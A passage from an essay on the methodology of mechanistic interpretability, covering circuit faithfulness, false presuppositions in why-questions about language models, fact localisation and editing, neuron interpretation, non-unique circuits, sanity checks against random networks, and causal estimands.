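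One likely reason is that people often write about the keys to the house or the car, so "the" becomes a strong candidate after "gave the keys to". If so, GPT-2 small may still have preferred the right name to the wrong one on most of these prompts. Those prompts would count as successes if the two names were the only alternatives, even though they count as failures when every word is an alternative. The accuracy figure does not show how often this happened.

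If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had dropped the failures, only 3 of the remaining 239 prompts would have had keys, down from 45 of 300. A circuit found on those 239 prompts would explain almost nothing about keys, and the filtered dataset would contain little sign of the problem.

They also looked for an answer inside the model, using features similar to those in attribution graphs. The feature most strongly associated with failure was on average about 56 times as active on the failed prompts as on the others. Its automatically generated label concerned encryption and security keys. Removing the feature from the 45 prompts with keys lowered accuracy from 6.7% to 4.4%, which counts against the explanation that the model confused house keys with cryptographic ones and lost track of the names. The same feature ranked first in only one of the five sets of prompts. On the full dataset, 146 features differed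 significantly between failures and successes, but only five did once they excluded the prompts with keys. Some of that drop is due to the smaller number of failures, but most of the apparent finding about failure on the task seems to have come from a single choice of object.

### Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree

An average can also hide prompts that the model gets right and the circuit gets wrong. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits for such prompts. One was the circuit for the Mary task. Another continues descriptions of a function's parameters in Python code, and the third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year.

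For each circuit, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts to make a million pairs. They gave everything outside the circuit its values from the counterfactual prompt and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
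| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the worst case for the Mary task, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become important when the object is romantic. The ten pairs alone are weak evidence for this, because four of the six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four of the ten all involve a basketball.

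This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' own. KL divergence penalizes a circuit that wrongly predicts "them", even if it ranks the two names correctly. The counterfactual prompts could also have a different object and place, so the circuit had to account for more than a change of names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso matched the object and place, the average divergence fell, but the worst pair for the Mary task was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In some of the worst cases, the circuit predicted the subject's name with high confidence, which is an error even if the question is only "Why Mary rather than John?"

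The circuit for later years performed much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Those cases were also easy to understand, since they combined a late year such as 1694, which has few correct continuations, with a counterfactual prompt about a year ending in 01, for which almost all continuations are correct.

### Changing the template and changing the words

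Two studies from 2026 varied the prompts systematically and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Wu and colleagues varied the sentence template. For subject-verb agreement, they used 15 templates, each in a singular and a plural version. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small and measured the share of connections the circuits had in common. The templates split into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Circuits also depended on the template for the Mary task, for comparing years and in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

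Their templates put the verb's subject in different positions. After "The book from the authors", the model has to carry the number of "book" past another noun to reach the verb. After "The authors that the book", the subject is the last word, so the model doesn't have to carry its number past anything. People call both tasks agreement, but they may well require different connections, which could account for part of the split.

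Makou and colleagues instead varied how common the words were. In their main task, a model reads five unrelated words, then a target word, then ten distracting words. It then reads the first five words again and has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band in the model's training text. They used four bands and a control set that mixes them, with three samples of prompts for each. Across five Pythia models, this produced 75 circuits.

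These circuits also differed in structure. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.366 on average. But two circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by 0.385, so most of the variation was not due to frequency.

The circuits largely worked on one another's prompts. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on more common words had an accuracy of 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring connections to appear in all five was too strict, because those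 connections alone recovered only 14% to 71%.

They then added the connections found in only one band to this strict core. These connections raised accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band.

Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism because they swapped the state at the last token, and the swap worked best late in the model, at layer 23 of 24 in one case. By then the model may already have computed the answer.

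A control experiment makes the overall result more convincing because it shows that the tests can detect a real difference in mechanism. The experiment used small models trained on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant copying a word from the prompt, and the other meant ignoring the prompt and using a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples with the same cue, but the connections specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other.

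### Keeping components or keeping connections

These results depend on how researchers run a circuit. In edge-level scoring, the connections in the circuit carry their normal values, and all others carry values from the counterfactual prompt. In source-level scoring, if a component has at least one connection in the circuit, all its outgoing connections keep their normal values. If the search selected one of a head's hundred outgoing connections, source-level scoring would also keep the other ninety-nine.

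Makou and colleagues scored the connections shared by all five conditions at both the edge level and the source level. Depending on the model, accuracy was between 12% and 62% at the edge level and between 51% and 99% at the source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

A source-level score can still be useful if the claim is only that certain components matter. But it is poor evidence for how information flows between them, because most of the connections that produced the score may not be in the published circuit. It can also make comparisons between datasets misleading, because two circuits that select different connections from the same heads are identical under source-level scoring, so researchers could not tell whether the selected connections transfer.

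### Do different templates need different answers?

The two studies do not simply conflict, because they varied different things and measured different things:

| | Wu and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The sentence template | The frequency of the words |
| Overlap | Almost zero between the two template groups | 0.37 to 0.76 between bands, depending on the model |
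| Main evidence | Which connections the circuits share | How well circuits work on other bands |

Makou and colleagues also repeated their main tests on verb agreement, using six-token prompts with another noun between the subject and the verb. The circuits again transferred well between frequency bands. GPT-2 small could still handle different sentence structures differently.

Makou and colleagues' results weaken the inference from low overlap to separate mechanisms. Their main task came closest to a change of template when they removed the ten distracting words. In Pythia-160m, the circuits for the two versions had an overlap of 0.539, but the full version's circuit still reached 88.9% on the shorter version, compared with 82.7% for the shorter version's own circuit. However, Wu and colleagues report a single case that suggests some circuits fail to transfer. They patched a circuit from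 one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

Two templates always pose two questions, because they give the topic different datasets, but one answer may serve both. Researchers could test this by running a circuit from one of Wu and colleagues' template groups on prompts from the other, keeping only the circuit's own connections and taking all other values from the new prompts' counterfactuals. They would need to compare its score with that of the other group's own circuit, and check that it works on fresh prompts from its original group. If it works on those prompts but fails on the other group's, the two questions need different answers.

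Even if a circuit works on both groups of prompts, the model could contain two routes, either of which is enough, like the inputs to an OR gate. Researchers should therefore remove each group's circuit from the full model and see on which prompts its performance drops. Without such a test, near-zero overlap is a good reason to suspect different mechanisms but doesn't establish them.

### One prompt, one family or a broader dataset

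One response to this variation is to explain one prompt at a time. *Query Circuits* proposes this for questions from real users, where no template exists. Each explanation then covers a single prompt rather than an average over many, and that prompt can be one the model gets wrong as easily as one it gets right. For multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its behaviour on average.

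The paper needed a new measure to show this, because ordinary faithfulness behaves badly on single prompts. With M for the model's score, C for the circuit's, x for the prompt and x′ for its counterfactual, the new measure is

1 − min( |M(x) − C(x)| / |M(x) − M(x′)|, 1 )

On one marketing question, the score was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the counterfactual, while the circuit scored 0.10. Ordinary faithfulness would be over 200%, even though the circuit favoured the right option and the model did not. The new measure is zero, which is more reasonable if the aim is to explain what the model did.

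A good circuit can be harder to find for a single prompt than for a whole dataset. With a budget of 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a single prompt of the Mary type recovered less than half of the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit found on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. *Query Circuits* attributes this partly to noise in the estimates of each connection's importance, which averaging reduces. A circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked better on the original prompt than the prompt's own circuit did, so the paper uses paraphrases to generate candidate circuits and looks for the best one. The search therefore still relies on similar prompts, even though the final claim is about only one. That claim is hard to check on new data because it predicts nothing about other prompts.

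Franco and colleagues take an intermediate approach, grouping single-prompt circuits into families. Their method traces what made each attention head attend where it did, without a counterfactual prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the Mary task split cleanly by which of the two names came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller clusters that matched differences in the prompts' wording.

The families can reveal detail that an average would hide. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a name mover whether the correct name comes first or second, but it receives different signals in each case. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. This cannot work when the correct name comes first, and the model then relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language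 model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

An explanation for a family of prompts applies to new prompts of the same kind, but researchers can't choose the families in advance, because name order matters most in one model and wording in another. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have one circuit by definition, much as a model has perfect accuracy on any dataset filtered to the prompts it gets right. They admit that researchers don't yet have a principled way to tell which templates belong together.

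The remaining option is a broader dataset that has more templates and objects and keeps the model's failures. The topic is then closer to the ability that the task's name suggests, but the average is more likely to combine several mechanisms. Training a model to have few connections might lead it to use one circuit for many templates. Wu and colleagues found that the overlap between templates rose as the connections in such models became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, which suggests that the model may just have been reusing the same parts for different purposes.

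Researchers who choose a broad dataset should ideally report scores for each template and object as well as the average, because the average can hide large differences. In the audit of GPT-2 small, overall accuracy was 79.7%, but it was 92.5% across seven objects and 6.7% on the eighth.

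## What should be said when the question assumes something false?

GPT-2 small gave the right name for only 6.7% of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts about keys. If someone asks why the model chooses the right name after "gave the keys to", a list of attention heads would mislead them, because the model usually doesn't choose it. The reply should say so instead, which van Fraassen would call a corrective answer. A why-question also presupposes that the alternatives to its topic are false and that there is a reason of the kind requested, and these assumptions can fail for a neural network.

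### The model does not do the task

Saurez and colleagues tested their method for finding circuits on four models, but left GPT-2 small out of the tests on multiple-choice questions "because there is no circuit in the model for it". Presumably they mean that the model doesn't reliably pick the right option, not that nothing in it produces its answers, since it assigns a probability to every token whatever the prompt. If so, "Why does GPT-2 small choose the right option?" has a false topic, and the corrective answer is that it doesn't reliably do so.

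Someone could still ask why the model preferred "A" to "B" on a particular question. This why-question has a true topic, but the answer might be that the model generally prefers "A", regardless of what it is asked.

"There is no circuit" also sounds like the result of a search, and a search would be poor evidence for it. Most search methods keep the highest-ranked components, so they return a circuit even for a model that guesses. Comparing the model's accuracy with chance gives better evidence.

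### The model says both things

A network outputs only probabilities, and a separate decoding rule turns them into text, so the question "Why did the model say 'Mary'?" wrongly assumes that the network outputs a word. On the prompt about the bottle of milk, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%. If the program always selects the most probable token, the text is always "Mary". If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, about seventy runs in a hundred will produce "Mary" and four or five will produce "John".

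When the model's output is sampled at random, "the model outputs 'Mary' here" and "the model outputs 'John' here" are both true. Asking why it outputs one rather than the other is like asking why Peter rather than Paul has a disease that they both have. The corrective answer is that the model outputs both, but outputs "Mary" about 15 times as often.

We can repair the question by asking why the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". These alternatives do exclude each other, which is another point in favour of the logit difference. We could also ask why a single run produced "John". The network computed the same probabilities in that run as in the runs that produced "Mary", so no fact about its attention heads can explain the difference. Asking for such a fact is much like asking why a uranium atom decayed at a particular moment. The network's components explain why "John" had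 a 4.5% chance, and the random draw accounts for its selection.

More than one next token may also be correct. "The Colosseum is in" has true continuations that begin with "Rome", "Italy" or "the", and a model may give each a substantial probability. The question "Why does the model think it's in Rome rather than Italy?" then needs correcting, because the model's output does not favour one location over the other. After "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", 54 two-digit endings are correct, so a sensible question about that task contrasts all the later years with all the earlier ones.

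### Where is this fact stored?

A question can have a true topic and exclusive alternatives but no answer of the kind requested. Researchers who ask why a model says the Space Needle is in Seattle often want to know where the model stores this fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for such places with causal tracing, a form of denoising in which the counterfactual prompt is the original with noise added to its subject. For the Space Needle, this noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The tracing effect is the share of this drop that restoring a few layers reverses.

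Since tracing pointed to early and middle MLP layers, Meng and colleagues designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The default layer for GPT-J, which has 28 layers, is layer 6. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there would be some knowledge to locate. For each fact, they traced the effects across layers and tried editing at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the effect is largest.

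Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at the layers that ROME and a related method normally use succeeded even for many facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

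Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But success at nearly every layer fits poorly with the idea that each fact has one location. The results were similar with other measures of success, a second dataset and another model.

Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to produce the right answer from the same noisy prompt that tracing uses, so that the two experiments shared an input and a goal. Even then, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early or middle layer worked better.

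Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They conclude that tracing shows which internal states carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights would alter the output. The question "Where is this fact stored?" presupposes a single place that fits both descriptions. Someone answering it about GPT-J should reply that there is apparently no such place, and ask which of the two the questioner wants to know.

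Later work has partly restored the case for searching for locations. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of editing and unlearning (making a model forget something) report far better results when they choose components by localisation than when they choose at random. It attributes this to the studies' focus on factual knowledge, which relies heavily on MLP layers. This is compatible with the earlier result, because making every edit in a good group of layers can beat random choice even if tracing each fact separately adds nothing. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) distinguishes causal involvement from editable storage and supplements tracing with tests on the weights. It found MLP layers that were important for making a model selectively forget chosen identities.

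These studies still can't check the locations they find against the true ones, which nobody knows in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that treating one method's results as the truth would only measure how far other methods agree with it. It therefore provides a testbed in which the location of the knowledge is known.

In some networks, the question of where a fact is stored has a good answer. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studies a network with an addressable memory. When the network recalled a fact, one part of the memory had a weight of 0.93 to 0.98, and interfering with a different part left recall intact. The network also used the same part when it needed the fact for the second step of a two-step question. Whether facts have locations is therefore an empirical question for each network.

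### What does this neuron stand for?

People also ask why a neuron is active on a sentence, and expect to hear which concept it represents. A common method is to find the sentences that activate the neuron most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a Google language model that summarises a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer as a neuron. For neuron 221, the answer depended on where the sentences came from:

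| Source | What the most activating sentences shared |
|---|---|
| Questions on Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They began with a date and described an event |
| Online novels | Somebody took out an object, such as a business card |

Anyone who had used only one source would have had a clear and apparently well-supported interpretation.

The full study used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron, strongly activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons), or had been drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns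 across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the most activating sentences in each come from different regions. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while another reported 0.56.

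The corrective answer for neuron 221 is that it doesn't stand for any one of these things. The narrower question of which Quora questions activate it most has a true answer. Some neurons do have a consistent relationship with particular words. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. In any single collection the figure was between 23% and 30%, so most of the relationships found in one collection would not hold in all the others.

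### "The" circuit for a task

Van Fraassen's theory requires at least one relevant truth, but "What is the circuit for indirect object identification?" also assumes that there is at most one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues found no paper that states this assumption but six whose wording presupposes it, including Wang and colleagues'. They tested it on networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one.

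Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways:

1. Starting with circuits, they tried every combination of neurons and connections and kept those that gave the right output every time when everything else was removed. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons before it.
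2. Starting with algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons that could play the part of the intermediate steps. To pass, the network and the algorithm had to give the same output whenever a step's value was replaced with its value from another input.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 readings each and 45,543 readings in total. The second found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two algorithms.

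A circuit in another XOR network can be read in many ways. One of its neurons has its highest value when both inputs are 0, its lowest when both are 1, and a value in between otherwise. If we count the neuron as "on" above −0.003, it is off only when both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. If we set the cut-off at 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. Either reading can be part of a consistent account of the whole circuit, which had 24 such accounts.

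Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond four didn't reduce them significantly further.

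Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Some of these counts exaggerate the disagreement. The whole XOR network is a perfect circuit that contains all the others, so the 85 circuits are not 85 competing explanations. The circuits only had to match the network's answers, and fewer would have passed if they had needed to match its exact output. On the other hand, the search for readings assigned each gate to a single neuron, so it missed any reading in which a gate combines several neurons. Overlapping circuits also don't explain why two different algorithms passed a causal test perfectly.

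The paper discusses either accepting several explanations, provided that each is useful for predicting or controlling the network, or tightening the criteria. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one, so Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and that every omission be justified causally. Alternatively, they suggest testing explanations against several complementary criteria. They also doubt that a unique explanation is always achievable, since classical mechanics has two formulations that make identical predictions.

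*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a stricter test does leave only one explanation. Neurons A and B both copy the input and feed into an OR gate. A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the output exactly, and choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B. But if A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the circuit with both passes. When no available test leaves a single explanation, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that passes.

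The better response depends on what the explanation is for. Knowing about A is enough to predict this network's output, but to stop the network from producing a 1 we also need to know about B, because disabling A alone would change nothing. A researcher who reports "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" has corrected the wording, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour still needs to know how many circuits produce it.

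### Would the method find an answer anyway?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for how many it made. The equivalent check in interpretability is to run a method on a network with random weights. If the results look just as good, they are not evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

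Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal state from a few active features, and researchers use them partly because single neurons are hard to interpret. The team trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described each feature, and the team scored each description by how well it predicted which tokens activate the feature.

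In the largest model, Heap and colleagues found that the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so a high score does not show that a feature represents something the model has learned. They did find a difference in the range of tokens that features responded to. In the random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers.

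Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also used artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

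*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the check into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

The paper tested probes against a hundred random networks, though twenty are enough for p to fall below 0.05. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random versions only at the middle layers.

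The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the words and random layers pass it on. The choice of random network is therefore another contrast. In the paper's test of whether Pythia-160m represents the locations of places, the random network had randomised layers but kept what the model had learned about individual tokens. The last layers of the trained model still did significantly better, which is evidence that they add something to that knowledge.

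A circuit needs a slightly different control. A random network won't reliably prefer "Mary", so the question about the Mary sentence has a false topic there. Researchers can ask instead whether their method finds an equally faithful circuit for whatever the random network happens to prefer. The other assumptions are also cheap to check:

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The model does the task | Compare its accuracy with chance, under the decoding rule that people will use |
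| It gives one answer rather than the other | Sample repeatedly, and see whether both answers could be right |
| A component has one meaning or location | Repeat the analysis on other text and with another kind of intervention |
| There is only one circuit | Disable the first circuit and search again |

### Why ask anyway?

Researchers can't check everything beforehand, and van Fraassen's theory doesn't require them to, since a question can arise from what people already accept even if it has no true answer. Kepler asked why there were exactly six planets, which was reasonable when astronomers knew of only six. The question has no true direct answer, but his attempts to find one led him to Tycho Brahe's observations, from which he worked out how planets move.

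The question of where models store facts has a similar history. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. The question also led to the prediction that edits should work best where tracing finds the fact, and testing that prediction exposed the false assumption.

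Asking a why-question without checking its assumption is riskier when the method would return an answer for any network. The engineers who wrongly believe that their conductor warped during the short circuit may eventually notice that no cause fits. Researchers using a circuit search that always returns its highest-ranked components would have no such sign of their mistake, so they have more reason to run the controls first.

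## Does stating the question add anything to describing the experiment?

A careful experimenter could compare a model with chance, sample its output repeatedly and search for a second circuit without knowing van Fraassen's work. A sceptic can go further and argue that stating the question is redundant. Suppose a paper lists its prompts, specifies which internal values it replaced with which, and reports that the logit difference fell from 4 to 1. Whether those statements are true doesn't depend on who reads them or what the reader wants to know. If the description is complete, it already contains the foil, the contrast between prompts and the kind of component that counts as relevant, so a why-question would only rename them.

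### Writing the context into the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* apply a similar argument to van Fraassen's bent conductor. When the question doesn't state the alternatives, different explanations seem right in different contexts. Once we ask why this conductor is bent while others are straight, it is arguably an objective matter whether an explanation accounts for the difference. The explanation seemed to depend on context only because the question left out the alternatives. The notes say that this works "at least sometimes". Someone defending a thoroughly pragmatic theory would therefore have to argue that some dependence on context remains however fully we state the question.

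Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, thinks that explanation still depends partly on our interests after the question is fully specified. He disagrees with a view he attributes to the philosopher James Woodward, that our interests affect which question we ask, but a fully specified question has only one correct explanation. Wayne replies that scientists who share a theory and its models can still have different standards of explanation, because some care more about prediction and others about intervention or realism.

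One of Wayne's cases is Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. Physicists can derive this from the difference in pressure between the object's upper and lower surfaces. In that derivation, the weight of the displaced fluid is just the product of its density, its volume and the acceleration due to gravity. They can also derive the principle from the conservation of energy, where that weight enters as a single quantity. Marc Lange holds that the second derivation makes the weight explanatory wherever the principle applies. Wayne argues that physical theory alone can't settle this and that a discipline's goals also matter.

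Circuit researchers have different goals too, such as predicting a network's output or disabling a behaviour, but they can say which one they have. Wayne gives a good reason to state an explanation's purpose along with everything else. Once the purpose is stated, there seems to be little about a circuit explanation that a researcher couldn't write down.

In *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?*, Carroll (2020) rejects two theses that form a more basic part of the theory. Van Fraassen, Woodward and Schaffer have defended elements of them. The Relevance Thesis is that the truth of a sentence such as "He got up because the milkman woke him" depends on which factors are relevant in the context. The Contrastivity Thesis is that its truth depends on a contrast that the context supplies.

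If he is right, it is simply true or false that GPT-2 small predicted "Mary" because its S-inhibition heads turned the name movers' attention away from "John". Someone who wanted to know why the model produced a name at all couldn't call this explanation false just because they had a different foil in mind, but they could still object that it didn't answer their question. That objection is enough for most practical purposes, since a true answer to the wrong question can mislead as badly as a false one.

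*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) suggests how context could matter without being built into the theory. It assumes little more than that "why" and "because" communicate dependence, usually causal, and argues that several typical features of explanation then result from how conversation works. Readers of a paper usually can't ask again after an unhelpful answer, as listeners in a conversation can, so its authors have more reason to state the question.

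### The estimand

Researchers in causal inference make a question exact by defining an estimand, which is the quantity a study aims to learn, as opposed to the procedure for estimating it. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) calls this the first step in a causal inference problem. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask interpretability researchers to define their estimands too, and to state which interventions a claim concerns and which rival hypotheses the evidence can't distinguish.

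For a patching experiment on a set of heads H, the estimand could be

τ = (1/|D|) Σ_x [ d(x) − d(x, with H's outputs taken from x′) ]

where D is the set of prompts, d is the logit difference and x′ is the counterfactual prompt for x. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) lists what researchers should name before they choose a method of estimation. Most of its list corresponds to some part of a why-question:

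| Part of the estimand | In the patching experiment | Part of the why-question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The prompts in D | Topic |
| Endpoint | The logit difference | Topic and foil |
| Intervention | Replacing H's outputs with their values on x′ | Prompt contrast and relevance relation |
| Summary measure | The average over D | Topic |
| Identifying assumptions | For example, that the rest of the model works as usual | Background |

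The list also includes a strategy for "intercurrent events", which are events after treatment begins that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as a patient switching drugs. Backup heads raise a similar problem, because researchers must decide whether to let them compensate for a patch or hold them at their original values, and the two choices give different estimands.

An estimand can be more exact than a question in words. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* distinguishes an effect on the particular students in a study from the average effect on similar students. Likewise, a claim about a circuit could concern only the 300 prompts tested or all the prompts their templates could generate. The question "Why does the model prefer the right name?" doesn't specify which set of prompts is meant.

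Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as "a quantity that would answer the question of interest" if we could compute it exactly, so we have to know the question before we can specify the estimand. They distinguish the estimand that a paper's narrative requires from the one that its method identifies. For example, a paper may call a set of components "the mechanism" for a behaviour when its patching experiment shows only that changing them shifts the model's output on average. A reader has to compare the experiment with the question the paper claims to answer to notice this gap.

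In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Few of the papers stated an estimand, so the annotators inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". The result shows how readers could take the claims, which may differ from what the researchers meant. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's undeveloped terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

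Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers stated the assumptions that would justify such claims. None of the ten papers they examined, including Wang and colleagues', had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had one either, but this is weaker evidence because the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details.

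One assumption behind activation patching is that the output measure reflects the property of interest. This assumption can be false even if a paper describes the measure perfectly. For example, a paper might use the logit difference between two names to support a claim about why the model produces a name.

### Can a real mechanism depend on a contrast?

A different reason to do without contrasts is that a network's mechanism is the same whatever anyone asks about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four properties of the explanations it seeks:

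- They are model-level, so they concern the network and its output probabilities, not the larger system that samples text or uses tools.
- They are ontic, meaning that they refer to real entities and not just to idealisations that help people understand or predict.
- They are causal-mechanistic, so they trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- They are falsifiable, so evidence could show that they are wrong.

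These conditions already narrow the relevance relation. The third excludes explanations by function, such as the claim that the model wrote "an" because "accountant" could follow it. The first excludes the question of why a program that samples at random printed "John" on one run.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network's own computations contain an ideal explanation of its behaviour. They call a proposed explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the model's on a chosen dataset. This is stricter than requiring only that the outputs match. The definition includes a dataset but no foil.

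In the toy model (A adds 4 to both names, B adds 3 to "Mary" and C takes 1 from "John"), an account that described only B and C would get some of the intermediate values wrong, so it wouldn't be fully faithful in this sense, but it would completely answer the question "Why Mary rather than John?" Both standards are reasonable, the first for an account of the whole computation and the second for an answer to one question about it.

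An ontic explanation can therefore be relative to a contrast. C lowers the logit of "John" whether or not anyone asks about "John", and the foil only determines whether C belongs in the answer. Craver and Kaplan's standard for a complete mechanism likewise includes only the factors relevant to P versus P′.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to allow this. They say the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and they endorse the saying that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision" and by a given metric. If the metric is a logit difference, the output whose logit is subtracted is the foil.

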